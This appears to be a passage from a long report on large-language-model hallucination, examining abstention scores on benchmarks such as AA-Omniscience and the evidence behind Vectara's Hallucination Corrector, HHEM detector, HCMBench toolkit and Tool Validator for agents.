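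A model can also misread text in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, requires no outside knowledge. The model receives the word as a few fragments instead of separate letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek's R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out. But R1 did much worse than V3 on Vectara's summaries, so better reasoning does not guarantee closer adherence to a source.

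The incentive to guess is not a complete explanation either. The leaderboard excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and does not penalize omissions, so it already rewards caution. A model might still carry over habits from post-training that rewarded full, informative answers. That would fit R1's true but unrequested remark that *Weekly Idol* is a South Korean programme, though nobody has shown this was the cause. In a summary, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to leave out a doubtful detail, which a model can do only if it recognizes the detail as doubtful.

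### Accuracy and abstention since 2025

For a time in 2025, hallucination seemed to be getting worse, because OpenAI's new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, made so many factual errors. OpenAI's post later compared o4-mini with a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

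The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy. But by being more cautious, the newer one made 49 fewer errors per 100 questions and gave only two fewer right answers. It was still not reliable, since more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. If each right answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −4 and o4-mini −51, both below the zero that a program would score by always saying "I don't know."

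In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a larger test of the same trade-off, *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as 0. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with *t* set at 0.5. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus first at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

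Scores rose steeply in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a lower score of 46. The published figures imply the following breakdown, with percentages rounded. The last column applies a penalty of 3 points per error.

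| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Fable would be the better choice for someone who can easily spot a wrong answer, because it gets more questions right. Carbon becomes the better choice once an error does a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. The harsher penalty is only an illustration, since Fable might abstain more often if its instructions included the penalty.

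Carbon's result is close to the cautious system Awadallah describes, which answers 60 questions out of 100, but about 7% of Carbon's full answers were wrong, far above 0.5%. However, the questions are difficult and test what a model remembers, which is a different task from answering from supplied documents, as Vectara's customers want.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it is not comparable with Vectara's. It is the share of the questions a model did not get right that the model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but its score was not among the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, with only about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1%. OpenAI's post explains how a small model can do so well. A model with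 no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether that is enough to answer.

Google's factual benchmark also shows how abstention can lower the share of all questions a model answers correctly. GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that it was right on 64.3% of those it attempted and 55.7% overall. Declining avoided some errors, but more than a third of its attempts still failed.

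Newer models do not always abstain more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%) but also gave more wrong answers, so its score did not change. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on a broader index partly to fewer hallucinations. These results show that models can combine wide knowledge with frequent abstention, but they do not show whether training that rewards abstention produced the improvement.

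Some influential tests have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues wanted. The main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. The company's latest legal benchmark is stricter and closer to the work Vectara's customers do. It checks agents' documents against the case files, and a single material hallucination means no credit, even if the work is otherwise perfect.

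## What Vectara sells as the remedy, and how far it works

Vectara's software at first retrieved facts for a model to use. It later began to score the model's answers, and since 2025 it has also corrected them. A newer product checks the actions an agent plans before the agent takes them.

Awadallah told AI Time Journal that retrieval is like studying the day before a chemistry exam. Even a student who attended every lecture needs to review, and retrieval gives a model the relevant facts just before it answers. He likened scoring to fact-checking a journalist's article before publication, since HHEM compares the model's answer with the retrieved facts. He expects this arrangement to last because it fits his preference for keeping reasoning separate from knowledge.

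The comparison to a newspaper's fact-checker overstates what HHEM can do. A fact-checker can call a source or find a second document, and may discover that the reporter's notes are wrong. HHEM has only the documents that the search returned, and it does not verify them, although Awadallah calls them "verified facts".

Scoring a bad answer also doesn't fix it. *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Jain, Kazi and Mendelevitch, 2024) describes Vectara's early attempt to correct such answers. The model receives the source documents and the finished answer, and tries to rewrite only the unsupported parts. It runs last, so a business can add it to an existing RAG system without changing anything else.

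### How the Hallucination Corrector works

Vectara launched the Hallucination Corrector on 13 May 2025, at first as a preview for its customers. The company calls it a guardian agent, meaning software that monitors another AI system and acts on its errors. Suleman Kazi, a machine-learning lead at Vectara, told VentureBeat that after a language model writes an answer, HHEM checks it against the sources. If the signs of hallucination exceed a set threshold, the corrector changes only the faulty words and explains what was wrong.

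Customers can also send text directly to the corrector, along with the source documents and, optionally, the user's question. If the corrector finds nothing wrong, it returns the text unchanged. If it finds no support for any of the text, it deletes everything and explains why. Vectara's *Correct Hallucinations API Definition* gives the example of a sentence that cites a "Martian Guide to Humanity" for the claim that the Earth has three moons. The corrector removes the sentence because there is no source for either the book or the moons.

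In another example on the same page, the correction leaves unsupported claims in place. The source text dates the Treaty of Versailles to 28 June 1919 and mentions the United States' major role. The summary gives the year as 1920, adds that the treaty officially ended the First World War, and names France, Britain, Italy and Japan as the main negotiators. The corrected version changes the year to 1919 and replaces Japan with the United States. It keeps the other three countries and the claim about the end of the war, though the source mentions none of them.

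These are still hallucinations by Vectara's definition, though a history student might not mind them. Someone probably wrote the example by hand, since its request uses a field name that can cause an error, according to the same page. The example is therefore poor evidence of how the corrector performs, but it illustrates how a minimal edit can fix the obvious mistakes and miss the rest.

Sometimes the tool should leave a summary unchanged. Kazi gave the example of a science-fiction book in which the sky is red. A summary that calls the sky red is correct, and a tool that changed it to blue would introduce an error.

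Customers can silently replace an answer with the corrected version, highlight the edits for their users, or show the original with the correction as a suggestion. Silent replacement is convenient, but it loses the safeguard Awadallah described to Se, in which software marks doubtful sentences for a person to review.

### The claim of under 1%

At the launch, Vectara (2025) announced that the corrector had consistently reduced hallucination rates to less than 1% for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which businesses commonly use. The announcement did not include the test set or the grader. It also left out the starting rate, so readers can't tell how much the corrector achieved. A reduction to 0.9% would be much more impressive from 20% than from 1.5%.

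SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) reported a result of about 0.9% from the company's initial testing. The figure may come from Vectara's old leaderboard. A copy on Ecosyste.ms, dated two weeks before the launch, gives the same rate for Mockingbird-2-Echo, just behind Google and OpenAI models at 0.7% and 0.8%. Vectara's *Introducing Mockingbird 2* identifies Echo as the company's own language model combined with its correction model. The match is uncertain because Luo and Qu, who wrote that post, put Echo at under 10 billion parameters, not under 7 billion.

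If that was the test, HHEM graded the summaries, and 0.9% means about nine in a thousand were faulty. More than half of the documents came from two public research collections, XSum-Factuality and FEVER, according to the appendix to *FaithBench* (2024). Most were short and much easier than those in the later collection, so a rate below 1% is weak evidence about error rates on long contracts or medical records.

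The company documented its 2024 experiments better. Jain and colleagues ran summaries by 15 models from the leaderboard through their corrector and scored them with HHEM before and after. The scores improved most for the models that had hallucinated most. The researchers also tested the corrector on two datasets with artificially inserted errors and on RAGTruth, which contains errors that models made while generating text. On RAGTruth, the corrector improved summaries by Mistral and Llama 2 models, while those by GPT models were already good and stayed that way.

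They also published failures. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model, often didn't follow its instructions and added material from outside the source. For example, when given a source with little more than the director, writer and cast of the comedy *Easy A*, it wrote that Emma Stone's character used a dating website after her boyfriend dumped her. The corrector deleted the boyfriend but kept the website, though neither was in the source. Jain and colleagues explain that their model usually made small edits, so it did poorly when most of a summary needed to be deleted.

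### HCMBench and rival correctors

Alongside the corrector, Vectara released HCMBench, an open-source toolkit that others can use to test such tools. It runs model responses and their sources from four public collections (RAGTruth, FaithBench, FAVABENCH and FACTS Grounding) through a corrector, then scores the results with detectors the user chooses, including HHEM. For comparison, it includes an "identity" corrector that returns every response unchanged.

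A corrector could avoid all hallucinations by deleting everything, so HCMBench also measures how many words and phrases the edited text shares with the original. This overlap would fall sharply if a corrector deleted most of the text, but would barely change if it turned a correct 1919 into 1920.

Vectara's *HCMBench* reports that two versions of the company's corrector beat the identity baseline, which leaves the text unchanged, "by a great margin". One is a small model that customers can run on their own computers, and the other is a stronger model that runs only on Vectara's servers. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, and two from outside the company decided the scores by majority vote. The result is useful evidence that the corrector is better than no correction, though that is an easy standard to meet.

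The toolkit also includes FAVA, an open corrector with 7 billion parameters, but Vectara does not discuss FAVA's score in its write-up. FAVA's existence also makes it hard to accept Vectara's claim in the launch announcement that its own corrector is "the first of its kind". Another rival, *HalluClean* (2025), handles a wider range of faults, including self-contradictions and mathematical problems with no solution. Its developers tested it on different collections, so their results do not show whether it performs better than Vectara's tool.

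### What a corrector can achieve

Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and a corrector catches 80% of the errors and fixes 90% of those it catches. The share that stays wrong is

5% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.4%.

Out of 1,000 answers, 50 start out wrong. The corrector catches 40 of these and fixes 36, leaving 14 wrong answers, or 1.4%. That is a large improvement, but still almost three times Awadallah's supposed floor of 0.5%. If the corrector still fixed 90% of the errors it caught, it would have to catch all 50 to reach that floor.

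This calculation assumes the corrector never damages a good answer. If it spoiled 36 of the 950 good ones, or 3.8%, it would cancel out its repairs. The margin for error is smaller with a better model. If only 1% of answers start out wrong, the corrector fixes about seven in 1,000, and spoiling 0.7% of the good ones would undo the benefit. A corrector therefore helps weaker models most, which fits Vectara's emphasis on small models.

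Catching 80% of errors may produce many false alarms. The public version of HHEM averaged about 66% balanced accuracy on human-labelled collections, though the commercial version may do better. At 66%, a detector that caught 80% of bad answers would also flag about 48% of good ones, or 460 of the 950. The corrector makes its own comparison and might leave nearly all of them unchanged. But if it made one in 20 of them wrong, it would add 23 wrong answers to the 14 that remained, for an error rate of 3.7%.

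### When the detector grades the correction

The measured result also depends on the grader. Suppose HHEM selects the answers for correction in the example, then scores all the answers again after correction. The ten wrong answers it missed the first time will pass again because the corrector never changed them. If HHEM also accepts the four failed repairs, the reported error rate will be 0% when the true rate is 1.4%.

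Mockingbird-2-Echo's score is open to this objection because HHEM is part of Vectara's correction pipeline and also grades the leaderboard. The 2024 experiments relied on HHEM as well. *HalluClean* has the same problem, since it measures its success by counting detected hallucinations before and after revision.

HCMBench reduces the problem because the two outside detectors can outvote HHEM, though they may make some of the same mistakes. The human labels in RAGTruth and FaithBench apply to the original responses, so they cannot show whether an edited sentence is right. A stronger test would have people read answers from before and after correction without knowing which was which. Vectara has put about 100 pairs of original and corrected summaries online, enough for a small version of this test.

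Even careful human graders could reward a harmful edit if they checked only for factual consistency with the source. Suppose a search returns an article about Silicon Valley Bank from before its collapse, but the model correctly names First Citizens as the owner. The corrector could treat that name as unsupported and replace it with the old owner, and the graders would count the change as an improvement.

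### Checking an agent's actions

Vectara announced its second guardian agent, the Tool Validator, on 11 December 2025. A "tool" is any outside function an agent can use, such as searching a calendar or cancelling an order. The Tool Validator checks an agent's plans before the agent acts, because software can correct a sentence before anyone reads it but may be unable to undo a payment or a deletion.

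Vectara's *Introducing a New Guardian Agent* describes checks for three kinds of mistake: missing or incorrect details in a request, necessary tools that the agent skipped, and unnecessary calls. Suppose a user asks for a meeting on Tuesday, and the agent proposes to create the event without checking for conflicts. A validator flags the missing step, the agent revises its plan, and the validator checks again, up to a set number of attempts. The software logs each intervention for people to review.

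To show why agents need this, Vectara (2025) quoted its chief product officer, Eva Nahari, as saying that tool-call accuracy in common open-source frameworks ranged from roughly 5% to 59%. In Vectara's *Guardian Agents Benchmark*, however, these figures are the share of runs in which both the final answer and the whole sequence of tool calls were right. This is a stricter measure than the accuracy of individual calls, since an agent that made four correct calls and one needless one could fail. The company tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, on 907 simulated tasks in areas such as email, customer service and financial analysis.

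A later version of the benchmark produced much higher scores. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 tasks, after excluding tasks with several equally valid solutions because marking them against a single expected sequence gave inconsistent results. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara's own platform, got 74.8% of the tasks right, and the worst got 63.0%. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but the earlier test may also have marked some reasonable plans as wrong.

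The choice of framework hardly affected the scores. Opus 4.5 scored 74.0% on LangChain and 73.7% on LlamaIndex, and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower on Vectara's platform than on either rival. That weakens the announcement's implication that open-source frameworks were at fault.

Longer tasks were harder, as Nahari and Mendelevitch had warned. Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3% on one-step tasks to 51.2% on seven-step tasks. This decline was much smaller than simple compounding predicts. If each step had an independent 82.3% chance of success, only about 26% of seven-step tasks would succeed (0.823^7).

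Naik and colleagues then added the validator's three checks to LlamaIndex. Opus 4.5 had previously passed 429 tasks and failed 151. With the checks, it passed 30 of the tasks it had failed and failed two that it had passed, which raised its success rate from 74% to 79%. Adding safety instructions to the prompt instead raised the rate by only 0.4 points. The checks helped every model and did little harm, but Opus 4.5 still failed four out of five of the tasks it had failed without them.

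Even this modest gain may be overstated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tasks and the expected tool sequences, ran the checks, and judged the results. Its checks of which tools a task needs would tend to match the sequences it had generated. Human reviewers approved every task, and the model's judgments matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't eliminate it.

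Research from outside Vectara on agents that operate a computer gives similar grounds for caution, though the setting is different. In *OSGuard* (2026), the best guardrail judged 79.9% of single actions correctly but did much worse on actions from full tasks. The hazards that misled agents also seemed hard for guardrails to recognize.

Some errors are easier to prevent with better tools than to catch with a validator. Vectara's *A Tool-shaped Hole* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could not make one accurate request through the main function for editing Google Sheets. Haiku succeeded after Vectara's staff split that function into a few simpler tools.

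Both lines of work continued in 2026. Vectara's *Quality and Evaluation* still documented the corrector in November. The Tool Validator's progress is less clear, because Naik and colleagues described its three checks as a proof of concept in July, seven months after the product's launch.

### Marketing and commercial interest

"Hallucination-Free", one of the boldest claims associated with Vectara, comes from the title Eye On A.I. gave its interview with Awadallah. Another, "A new LLM achieves 0% hallucinations", appears in Vectara's own list of blog posts. That post is a joke, but the list doesn't mark it as one.

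The company's serious material makes less extreme but still ambitious claims. Vectara's *Hallucination correction* describes the corrector as "reducing or eliminating hallucinations". That can be true of a single summary, and it fits Awadallah's distinction between a model and the software around it. A sales page from May 2026, Vectara's *Guardian Agents for Trusted and Scalable AI*, offers "Set and forget guardrails to bet your business on". This is much harder to defend, because in the company's own tests most agent failures got past the guardrails, which also call for human help if an agent cannot fix its plan.

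Vectara's account of the problem also varies with what it is selling. In the post that introduced the Tool Validator, Vectara warned that agents "constantly mess up" and blamed a fundamental flaw in their design. *A Tool-shaped Hole*, which promotes the company's range of tools, calls current models "smart enough to trust". Models had improved in the meantime, but the evidence on agents doesn't support so large a change in tone.

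Vectara's business depends on customers believing that models will keep making errors and that Vectara can catch them. Customers would have less reason to buy a corrector if they expected models to become reliable on their own, and they might avoid AI altogether if they expected errors to persist but doubted that Vectara could catch them.

However, much of the evidence against Vectara's claims comes from its own staff, who have helped publish their tools' failures as well as successes. Anyone can download the public version of HHEM or use HCMBench to test a rival corrector. A business considering Vectara's corrector could also run it on a sample of its own documents and have staff count the errors before and after.
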